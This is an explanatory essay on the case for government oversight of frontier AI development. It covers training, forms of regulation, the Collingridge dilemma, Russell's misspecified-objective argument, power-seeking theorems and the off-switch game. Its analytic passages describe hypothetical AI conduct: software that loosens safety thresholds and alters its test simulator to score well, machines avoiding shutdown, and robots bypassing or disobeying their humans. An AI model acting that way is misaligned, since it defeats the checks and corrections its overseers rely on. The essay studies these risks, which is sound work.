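# Arguments for Government Oversight of Advanced AI Development

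## What government oversight of AI development means

Government oversight of AI development is government authority over how companies build and release the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It ranges from requiring companies to publish safety plans to an outright ban. These systems are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract. Engineers call the most capable models at a given time frontier models. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. "Developer" here means such a company, and "advanced AI" means frontier models and the more capable systems that people expect to follow them.

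Governments already regulate much of what people do with AI, since laws against fraud or discrimination apply whatever tool the offender used. The dispute is about whether the development of AI also needs public rules. The European Union has decided that it does for the largest models, and bills now before the US Congress would create such rules. Much of the dispute depends on how developers make these models, which differs from how engineers make most other products.

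### How developers train a frontier model

A conventional program is a list of instructions that people wrote, so when it misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it. A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly the units in a network of simple calculations act on one another. Nobody writes the weights; a training program sets them by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors, an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, identifies this learning from data as what separates deep learning from ordinary software engineering. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same point about his own company's work in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Most techniques in modern AI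 harness the results of one simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, although from a distance modern AI can look like older software, with a separate technique for each ability.

Training needs an objective, a score that the training program tries to improve. In the first stage, pretraining, the objective is prediction. The program shows the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, a word or piece of a word). The score, which engineers call the loss, is the average

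$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gave it one in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Lower is better, and the only way to a low loss across billions of passages is to pick up the regularities in them, which include grammar, facts, and the steps of a proof or a computer program.

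A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the second stage, developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or carries out a task, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring results more likely. The score can be based on whether the answer is correct in mathematics and coding, while for tone or helpfulness it is usually based on some record of what people prefer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In both stages, the developer chooses the data and how to score the model's output, but nobody plans in detail how training turns those choices into weights.

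Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes. A common reference point is $10^{26}$ operations. A data center with 20,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 58 days to reach it. Regulators like this measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the research group Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy for what a model can do, though it is a loose one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), because better methods can substitute for more arithmetic. Anderljung and Korinek, who favor rules on developers, write in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that capability is itself only a proxy for risk.

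Because models are made this way, a developer can finish one without knowing everything it can do. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers had been using it widely for nine months before anyone found that asking it to think step by step made its answers much better. The model had this ability all along, but no document or line of code recorded it. An inspector therefore has to test a frontier model to learn what it can do, and the tests reveal only the abilities that testers thought to check for.

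### Rules on development and rules on use

Rules on development govern what happens before a model reaches its users: training, testing, the developer's internal use of the model, and the decision to release it. Rules on use govern what people then do with it, such as screening job applicants, reading X-rays or deciding who gets a loan. The usual comparison is aviation. Anderljung and Korinek point out that in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may pilot it, how airlines maintain it, how passengers behave and where it may land.

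A single danger can often be met at several points. Suppose the worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A rule on training could have the developer leave certain data out. A rule on release could restrict the model to vetted researchers. Further downstream, the government could require companies that synthesize DNA to screen their orders for dangerous pathogens, and never touch the model at all. (President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 included measures toward such screening.)

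Rules on use can draw on information that developers often lack. A hospital or a bank knows what it is using a model for, and its regulator knows the field, while a developer often cannot tell from a request whether the person behind it means harm. But a rule on use does not apply until somebody uses the model for a regulated purpose, and a developer may first run the model inside the company for months, for instance to write the code for its successor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know especially little about such internal use. Release can also be irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model) cannot call them back.

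British policy has moved from regulating the use of AI towards regulating its development. In July 2022 the government's position was to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Two years later the Labour Party won an election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It had not passed those rules when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

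### The forms of oversight, from disclosure to prohibition

At the lowest level of oversight, the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary industry standards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, attributes this position to the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Every higher level places some new duty on developers.

Disclosure is the lightest form of oversight. The developer must tell the government or the public certain things, such as its safety policies, its test results or its plans for a large training run, and may then proceed as it likes. Companies could disclose more than people often assume. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well its staff can oversee the actions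 of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic did this voluntarily, whereas oversight in the sense used here would make such reports a legal duty, with penalties for omissions.

An outside audit checks whether the disclosures are true. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anderljung and Korinek argue that auditors need independence and resources, and that they should search for flaws instead of running a fixed list of tests.

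Courts enforce liability, mostly after harm has occurred. People harmed by a model can sue its developer, which gives the developer a financial reason to take care. No official has to decide in advance what counts as safe. But victims must prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Anderljung and Korinek think that holding companies liable for reckless releases in the United States would probably require new legislation.

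Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model, as most countries require for medicines. The company must usually show that its product is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. Disclosure rules can give a government much less power than licensing does. Anderljung and Korinek observed in January 2024 that, under the reporting duties then in force, the US Department of Commerce might learn that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do about it.

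Limits on pace restrict how fast capabilities grow across the whole field, even where no model has failed a test. Pachocki has proposed a voluntary version in which developers would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a given milestone. In a public version, a government would set and enforce the limits. Choosing what to measure is hard. Kaplan, who welcomes the proposal, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever a model gains from it.

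Prohibition is the strongest form of oversight. It may cover one practice, all training above some level, or the whole line of research, and it may last for months or indefinitely. Some advocates want an international treaty that imposes a prohibition.

The ranking is approximate, because the details matter as much as the type. Liability with unlimited damages might restrain a developer more than a license that an agency grants to every applicant. Most serious proposals also combine forms of oversight.

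### Externalities, capture and the Collingridge dilemma

Three ideas from economics and the study of technology recur throughout the debate.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and that the parties therefore tend to ignore. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) applies the idea to AI, arguing that the organizations that build these systems are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a company would earn an extra \$1 billion by releasing a model a month early, but doing so carries a 1% chance of an accident costing other people \$500 billion. The expected harm is \$5 billion, so the early release is a net loss for society. But if the company is worth \$50 billion, a court could take no more than that, so the company's own expected loss is only \$0.5 billion. It still expects to profit from releasing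 early, even under a perfect liability law. Externalities can also be benefits. If the early release would let outside scientists find a cure that the company could never charge for, the company has too little reason to hurry.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to favor the firms they should restrain. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator of frontier AI needs people who understand frontier AI, and most of them work for developers. Large firms may even welcome compliance costs that they can easily absorb, since those costs can keep small rivals out of the market. Anderljung and Korinek accept that their proposals could concentrate the market, and suggest subsidizing smaller players and using antitrust law in response. Firms can also press for weaker rules. Ritchie and colleagues mention fear of losing foreign investment, particularly American, as one possible reason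 for the British government's delay. This is bargaining power, which is milder than capture but can lead to it.

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, society can still control it but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies the dilemma to AI, adds that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. His remedy was to keep technologies flexible and take steps small enough that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

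The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a version for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma": acting too early risks rules that fail or do harm, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed. A related difficulty is the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats as compounding Collingridge's. (It is a different thing from pacing in the sense of limits on how fast AI advances.)

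The dilemma applies to laws as well as to technologies. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes tend to last, so a poor early rule may be hard to remove. They cite a 1992 American home audio recording law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also observe that an agency takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

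### The five claims

The case for government oversight of AI development rests on five claims:

1. Advanced AI could do very large harm.
2. Developers, left to themselves, will not prevent that harm.
3. Government action would improve matters, after counting its own errors and costs.
4. The rules must reach development as well as use.
5. Governments must put the rules in place before the harm appears.

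These claims are separate, though people often argue as if they had to be accepted or rejected together. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a bad new heart drug could kill thousands of patients. One person may trust the manufacturer to test it properly, because a scandal would ruin the firm, and so reject the second claim. Another distrusts the manufacturer but rejects the third claim, because she believes that a slow drug agency causes more deaths through delay than it prevents through caution. Someone who accepts an agency, but wants it to supervise the doctors who prescribe the drug and not the laboratory, rejects the fourth. A person who accepts the first four claims may still prefer to let the drug go on sale, watch for side effects and withdraw it if they appear, and so reject only the fifth.

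Positions on AI divide in the same way. The British policy of 2022 gave government a role but did not go as far as the fourth claim. Winter and Bullock accept that a truly transformative AI would require some government oversight, but they split the fifth claim in two. They argue that governments should build expertise and legal authority now, but wait to impose restrictive rules until the need for them is clear.

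Stricter forms of oversight also require more confidence in the claims. Somebody who doubts that advanced AI is very dangerous can still support a disclosure law, because it imposes little burden and would help settle the question. Supporting a licensing requirement takes more confidence, especially in the third claim, because an agency that judges badly can keep useful products from the public. To support a lasting prohibition, a person needs to believe nearly all of the claims in a strong form, and also that the harm avoided outweighs all the benefits the technology would have brought.

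## The danger of misspecified objectives, 1960 to 2019

One of the oldest arguments that advanced AI could do very large harm is that people may give a machine an objective that differs from what they want. The machine can then hurt them by pursuing that objective well, without malfunctioning. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point in 1960. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, developed it into a full argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

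### Wiener and Good

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the view, held by many of his contemporaries, that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put into it, and that they would therefore always stay in charge. His main evidence was checkers programs that used the record of past games to adjust how they valued a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

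Wiener saw the greatest danger where people have described their purpose to a machine incompletely and the machine acts too fast for them to step in. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. In a graver example, a machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere in time, the purpose they give the machine has to be "the purpose which we really desire".

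Wiener also wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance. Pachocki's 2026 proposal for common limits, described above, has much the same aim. Wiener addressed his advice to scientists and did not propose a law.

Five years later, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to think there might be little time to correct mistakes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine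 would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument makes a feedback loop plausible but does not establish how fast it would run. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the loop could run slowly or stop. If it runs fast, people may have few chances to notice a bad objective and change it.

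### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay that restates the argument of his book, begins with what he calls the standard model of AI. A machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objective, and people supply the objective. A navigation program looks for the route with the lowest cost. In reinforcement learning, the program looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes

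$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $R$ is the reward for that state, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains no check on whether $R$ matches what people want. Russell notes that control engineers, statisticians and economists work the same way, each with some fixed quantity to minimize or maximize.

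A fixed objective is harmless in chess, because the rules define winning. Most real tasks have no such definition. When a system recommends a medical treatment, the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer and the taxpayer all matter, and nobody has a full list of them at the start. Russell compares the designer to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. In an example from his book, people ask a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

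A rule against experimenting on people without their consent would deal with this case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that designers can usually patch an objective once they have identified a failure, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine software that runs an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The software loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This improves its score but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

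A better reply is that people rarely spell everything out for each other either. Someone sent to buy coffee knows not to snatch a cup from another customer. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that language models have absorbed much of this background knowledge. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent system would need its goals stated as crudely as in Russell's example.

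The example is considerably weaker now that a model can learn a good deal about human values from text, because a designer no longer has to write them down from nothing. But a model can correctly describe what people want in conversation and still, during a task, do whatever its training rewarded. Tests in 2025 and 2026 examined how often present models do this.

### Why more capability makes an incomplete objective worse

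An incomplete objective is often better than none at first. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this stops being true. In their model, people care about several goods that share a limited resource, and they always prefer more of each. The machine's objective includes only some of these goods, and the machine keeps changing the world as long as it can raise its score.

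Their illustration is a social media feed with four goods: ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. What people want is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, and the model represents this by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to at most 100. The designers measure revenue and engagement quality, so the objective is the sum of those two. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the machine then moves resources toward the goods it is scored on:

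| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The squares add up to 100 in every row. At the start, a little of the shared resource adds about seven times as much to the total when it goes to revenue or engagement quality as when it goes to the other two goods, so people gain at first even though the objective is incomplete. At the midpoint, all four goods are equally worth increasing, and the total is at its maximum. The machine continues because the score can still rise, and by the end people are worse off than when they started, and worse off than if a weaker optimizer had stopped halfway.

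Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalizes the last row. If the process settles anywhere, it settles where every unnamed good is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could slightly reduce an unnamed good that was still above its minimum, use the freed resource for a named good and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That alone is not a disaster, since in the example no good falls below zero and the result is a mediocre feed. The second theorem is more alarming. It shows that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable, and at least one good left out of the objective must be able to fall very far. Suppose the first extra point of revenue lowers well-being by 1 point, the second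 by 10 and the third by 100. Three points of revenue then lower well-being by 111 points, and a fourth would still score higher on the machine's objective. The theorem holds for every method of optimization, so a better algorithm would not prevent this. Applying the theorem to a real system means assuming that the goods left out can fall that far, which is much more plausible for a system that controls an electricity grid than for one that sorts holiday photographs.

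Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every good not named in its objective exactly as it was, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard because the designers would have to protect things they have not listed. The second is for people to check the results regularly and then change the objective or stop the machine. In the example, a designer who checked the feed halfway through and stopped there would have the best outcome available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction can guarantee improvement if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not interfere with their ability to correct it. Wiener had made a similar point about speed, without a proof.

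Marklund and colleagues approach the same problem by asking how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and they show that

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits about people's real preferences that the objective must carry, $q$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $v$ is the minimum chance of a safe result that people will accept, and $p$ is the chance that the machine can bring about a given outcome. A small $p$ raises the requirement because the objective needs many fallback options. If 1% of outcomes are safe, people want at least an even chance of a safe one, and $p$ is one in a billion, the objective must carry about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is far less than the text used to train a frontier model.

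Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information required in practice to be prohibitive. Describing a single outcome for a complex system might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their estimate depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare. In the basic theorem, they also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas trained models are useful largely because they generalize. A second version allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. They acknowledge that most cases in the earlier literature of reward hacking (getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task) were benign. They also prove that optimizing even a crude objective can be better than not optimizing at all if capability is limited by the right amount.

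### Social media feeds as a test

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell's main real-world example is the social media feed. He writes that the algorithms that choose posts typically maximize clicks or something similar, and in doing so learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He adds that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries. He reports no test of the manipulation claim, but cites a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote, whose headline called for drug-style trials of AI algorithms.

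The example includes several claims, and the evidence for them varies. The mildest, that a feed ranked for engagement neglects things its users care about, has decent support. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

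The link to polarization is weaker. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. The experiment could not show the effects of a decade of ranked feeds, or whether rankings change what politicians and publishers produce for everyone. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the feed as a proven case of large harm.

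Neither study tested the claim about manipulation, which is the one closest to Russell's general argument. For that claim to be true, an algorithm must have changed people's tastes because doing so raised its later score. This could happen with an algorithm that maximizes clicks over months, but not with one that only picks the post most likely to be clicked right now. An investigator would have to find out which kind a company uses and what it learned to do.

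The feed also differs from the Midas story in who is harmed. Midas was the victim of his own wish, but a company that maximizes engagement may get the revenue it wants while its users and the wider public are harmed. Better engineering alone would not remove this externality.

### Why almost any objective gives a reason to avoid shutdown

If people could always switch off a machine that was doing harm, a bad objective would be a manageable problem. Russell argues that they may not be able to. In an essay for the online publication OpenMind, he credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the observation, in 2008, that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their own existence. This requires no survival instinct. A machine that has stopped running cannot achieve its objective, so staying on is useful for almost any objective. Russell's slogan, from his 2019 slides *Provably Beneficial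 AI*, is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A subgoal of this kind, useful for many different final goals, is called an instrumental goal, and acquiring money or computing power is another. (Russell's own remedy was to design machines that remain uncertain about what people want.)

Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines have no drive to survive unless people build one in. To settle whether the argument needs such a drive, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned it into mathematics. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it for a state $s$ as

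$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward the machine can collect starting from $s$, and the average runs over a whole range of possible reward functions $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being there, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the machine can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Options are worth having even before anyone has picked a goal.

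A small example shows how most reward assignments can favor avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of three places: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these places in six ways, and being off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand possible places, being off would be best in one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains a relabeled copy of the outcomes another choice leads to, the first choice is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned rewards. They apply this result to Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards favor staying alive, even if those rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring.

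The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has finitely many states, that the machine can observe it fully, and that the machine follows a perfectly optimal policy. "Most" refers to a count of reassigned rewards, not the probability that engineers would choose a dangerous one. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good objective, but suspect that doing so is hard. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such machines would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

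Later work tried to describe real systems more closely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that a system that has learned a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that Turner has warned against assuming that trained systems optimize their reward. Training adjusts a model's weights toward higher scores, but the finished model may pursue something else or have no definite goal.

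Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe, even if its assumptions hold. He thinks it gives a reason to expect that a machine trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but it does not show that machines would try to do so. He writes that money would help him with most of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He also objects to the counting, because the result changes if the single "off" state is replaced with a large set of harmless states that the machine can never leave. In the robot example, a hundred harmless variants of being off would make shutdown optimal in 100 cases out of 102. He argues that either this gives designers an easy fix, or a sensible machine would treat all the variants alike, in which case counting states reveals little about what it will do. His last objection is that a trained system's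 values are not a random draw. He values helping an old woman across the street above robbing her, and that preference is not a matter of luck just because there are many worse ways to treat her.

These objections seem right about what the theorem can prove. It cannot give the probability that a real model resists shutdown, and nobody should cite it as evidence of that probability. The objections do not refute the point Turner and colleagues set out to establish, that a machine needs no humanlike instinct to have a reason to stay on. A developer who wants a model to accept shutdown has to train it deliberately to do so and then test whether the training worked.

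### What the argument leaves out

Together these arguments show a hazard, but getting from there to catastrophe takes several more steps. Thorstad sets out a version of them from Joe Carlsmith's long report on the subject. Carlsmith's premises are that (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build sufficiently powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Giving each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, yields a 26% chance of catastrophe. Giving each a 50% chance yields less than 2%. Either risk would be intolerable in a new airplane, so a person can doubt much of the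 argument and still want precautions.

People who want precautions may still disagree about who should take them. When a machine fails its own developer, as in the Midas story, the developer has every reason to fix it. Russell expects economic incentives to favor strict standards early on, because one company's failure would damage the whole industry. But the careless company would bear only part of that damage, so an externality remains despite the shared interest. The case for public rules therefore needs evidence about how developers behave, which a theorem about objectives cannot provide.

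The argument is more useful for deciding where rules should apply. Developers shape a model's objectives during training, and a machine that resists correction is hardest to deal with once it is in use. These facts favor rules on development, but they don't show that an agency could write good ones or make everyone follow them. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement because governments have failed to contain malware and somebody could deploy an unsafe design on purpose. He also thinks researchers must first agree on designs for safe systems to give policymakers concrete guidance on what to require. No such agreement existed when *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019.

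## Machines designed to be uncertain about human goals, 2016 to 2026

Russell thought governments would need agreed designs for safe machines before they could say what the law should require. His own candidate gives up the fixed objective. In his slides, Russell rests it on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
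3. It learns about them from human behavior.

"Preferences" covers everything a person cares about, not only the current task. A machine sent for coffee does not need its owner's opinion of every object in the house. Her request is evidence that she values coffee more than the machine would otherwise have estimated, and the machine can leave everything else as it was. Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually safe, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

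Stuart Russell uses the term "provably beneficial AI" for systems whose design guarantees, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with them. Most of the dispute is about those assumptions. If engineers could give such a guarantee for advanced AI, a legislature could make it a specific legal requirement.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers what rewards would explain the behavior. Used directly, this technique has two flaws. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. Also, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows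 the robot where the backup supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the heat.

In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity $\theta$, which stands for the human's preferences. The human knows $\theta$, while the machine has only a prior, a probability for each value that $\theta$ might take. Together they try to maximize

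$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the machine at step $t$, and the other symbols mean what they did in the standard model. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, without anyone programming either behavior.

In one of their examples, a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the robot initially considers every way of dividing a total value of 1 between the two equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and it then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she strongly favors staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the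 robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The best behavior for someone with a robot assistant therefore differs from the best behavior for someone working alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the state of the world and the machine's current beliefs about $\theta$. This reduces the two-player problem to a one-player planning problem, which is much easier to solve than two-player problems in general but can still be very hard.

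### The off-switch game

The same researchers then applied the model to shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with one possible action, whose value to the human is $U$. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

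$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +50 to the human with probability 0.6 and -50 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times 50-0.4\times 50=10$ on average. If the robot waits and the human never errs, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6\times 50=30$ on average. The robot therefore gains 20 over acting at once by leaving its off switch alone. It loses nothing by being switched off, because she does this only when the action would have hurt her.

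Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at random with probability $e$. Waiting is worth $0.6\times 50(1-e)-0.4\times 50e=30-50e$, which is more than 10 only while $e$ is below 40%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes she can make before it has a reason to bypass her:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
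|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 45 | 47.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 49 | 49.5 | 1% |

In each row, the limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong. The robot has a reason to defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who never errs. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For a human who does err, they assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

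$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly her decision responds to the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty adds to the incentive to wait, and a strong expectation either way reduces it. If her choices have nothing to do with $U$, the first term disappears and the switch is no more informative than a lightning strike. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

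Engineers cannot solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain. In the paper's calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was easier to stop but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that it will probably be harder to give machines incentives to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

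### What the proof assumes

The theorem is sound, but its assumptions are demanding. It assumes that the human knows what is good for her and sees everything relevant, that the machine's payoff is exactly hers and its prior is right, that the game lasts one round, and that waiting does not lower the payoff. If waiting lowered the payoff by 25 in the first example, deferring to a perfect human would be worth 5, and the robot would do better to act.

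*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that estimates a person's preferences from a series of her orders. If she sometimes errs, a robot that acts on a good estimate does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. This is good if its model of her is right. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things she cared about obeyed too little, and could serve her worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to and still did well.

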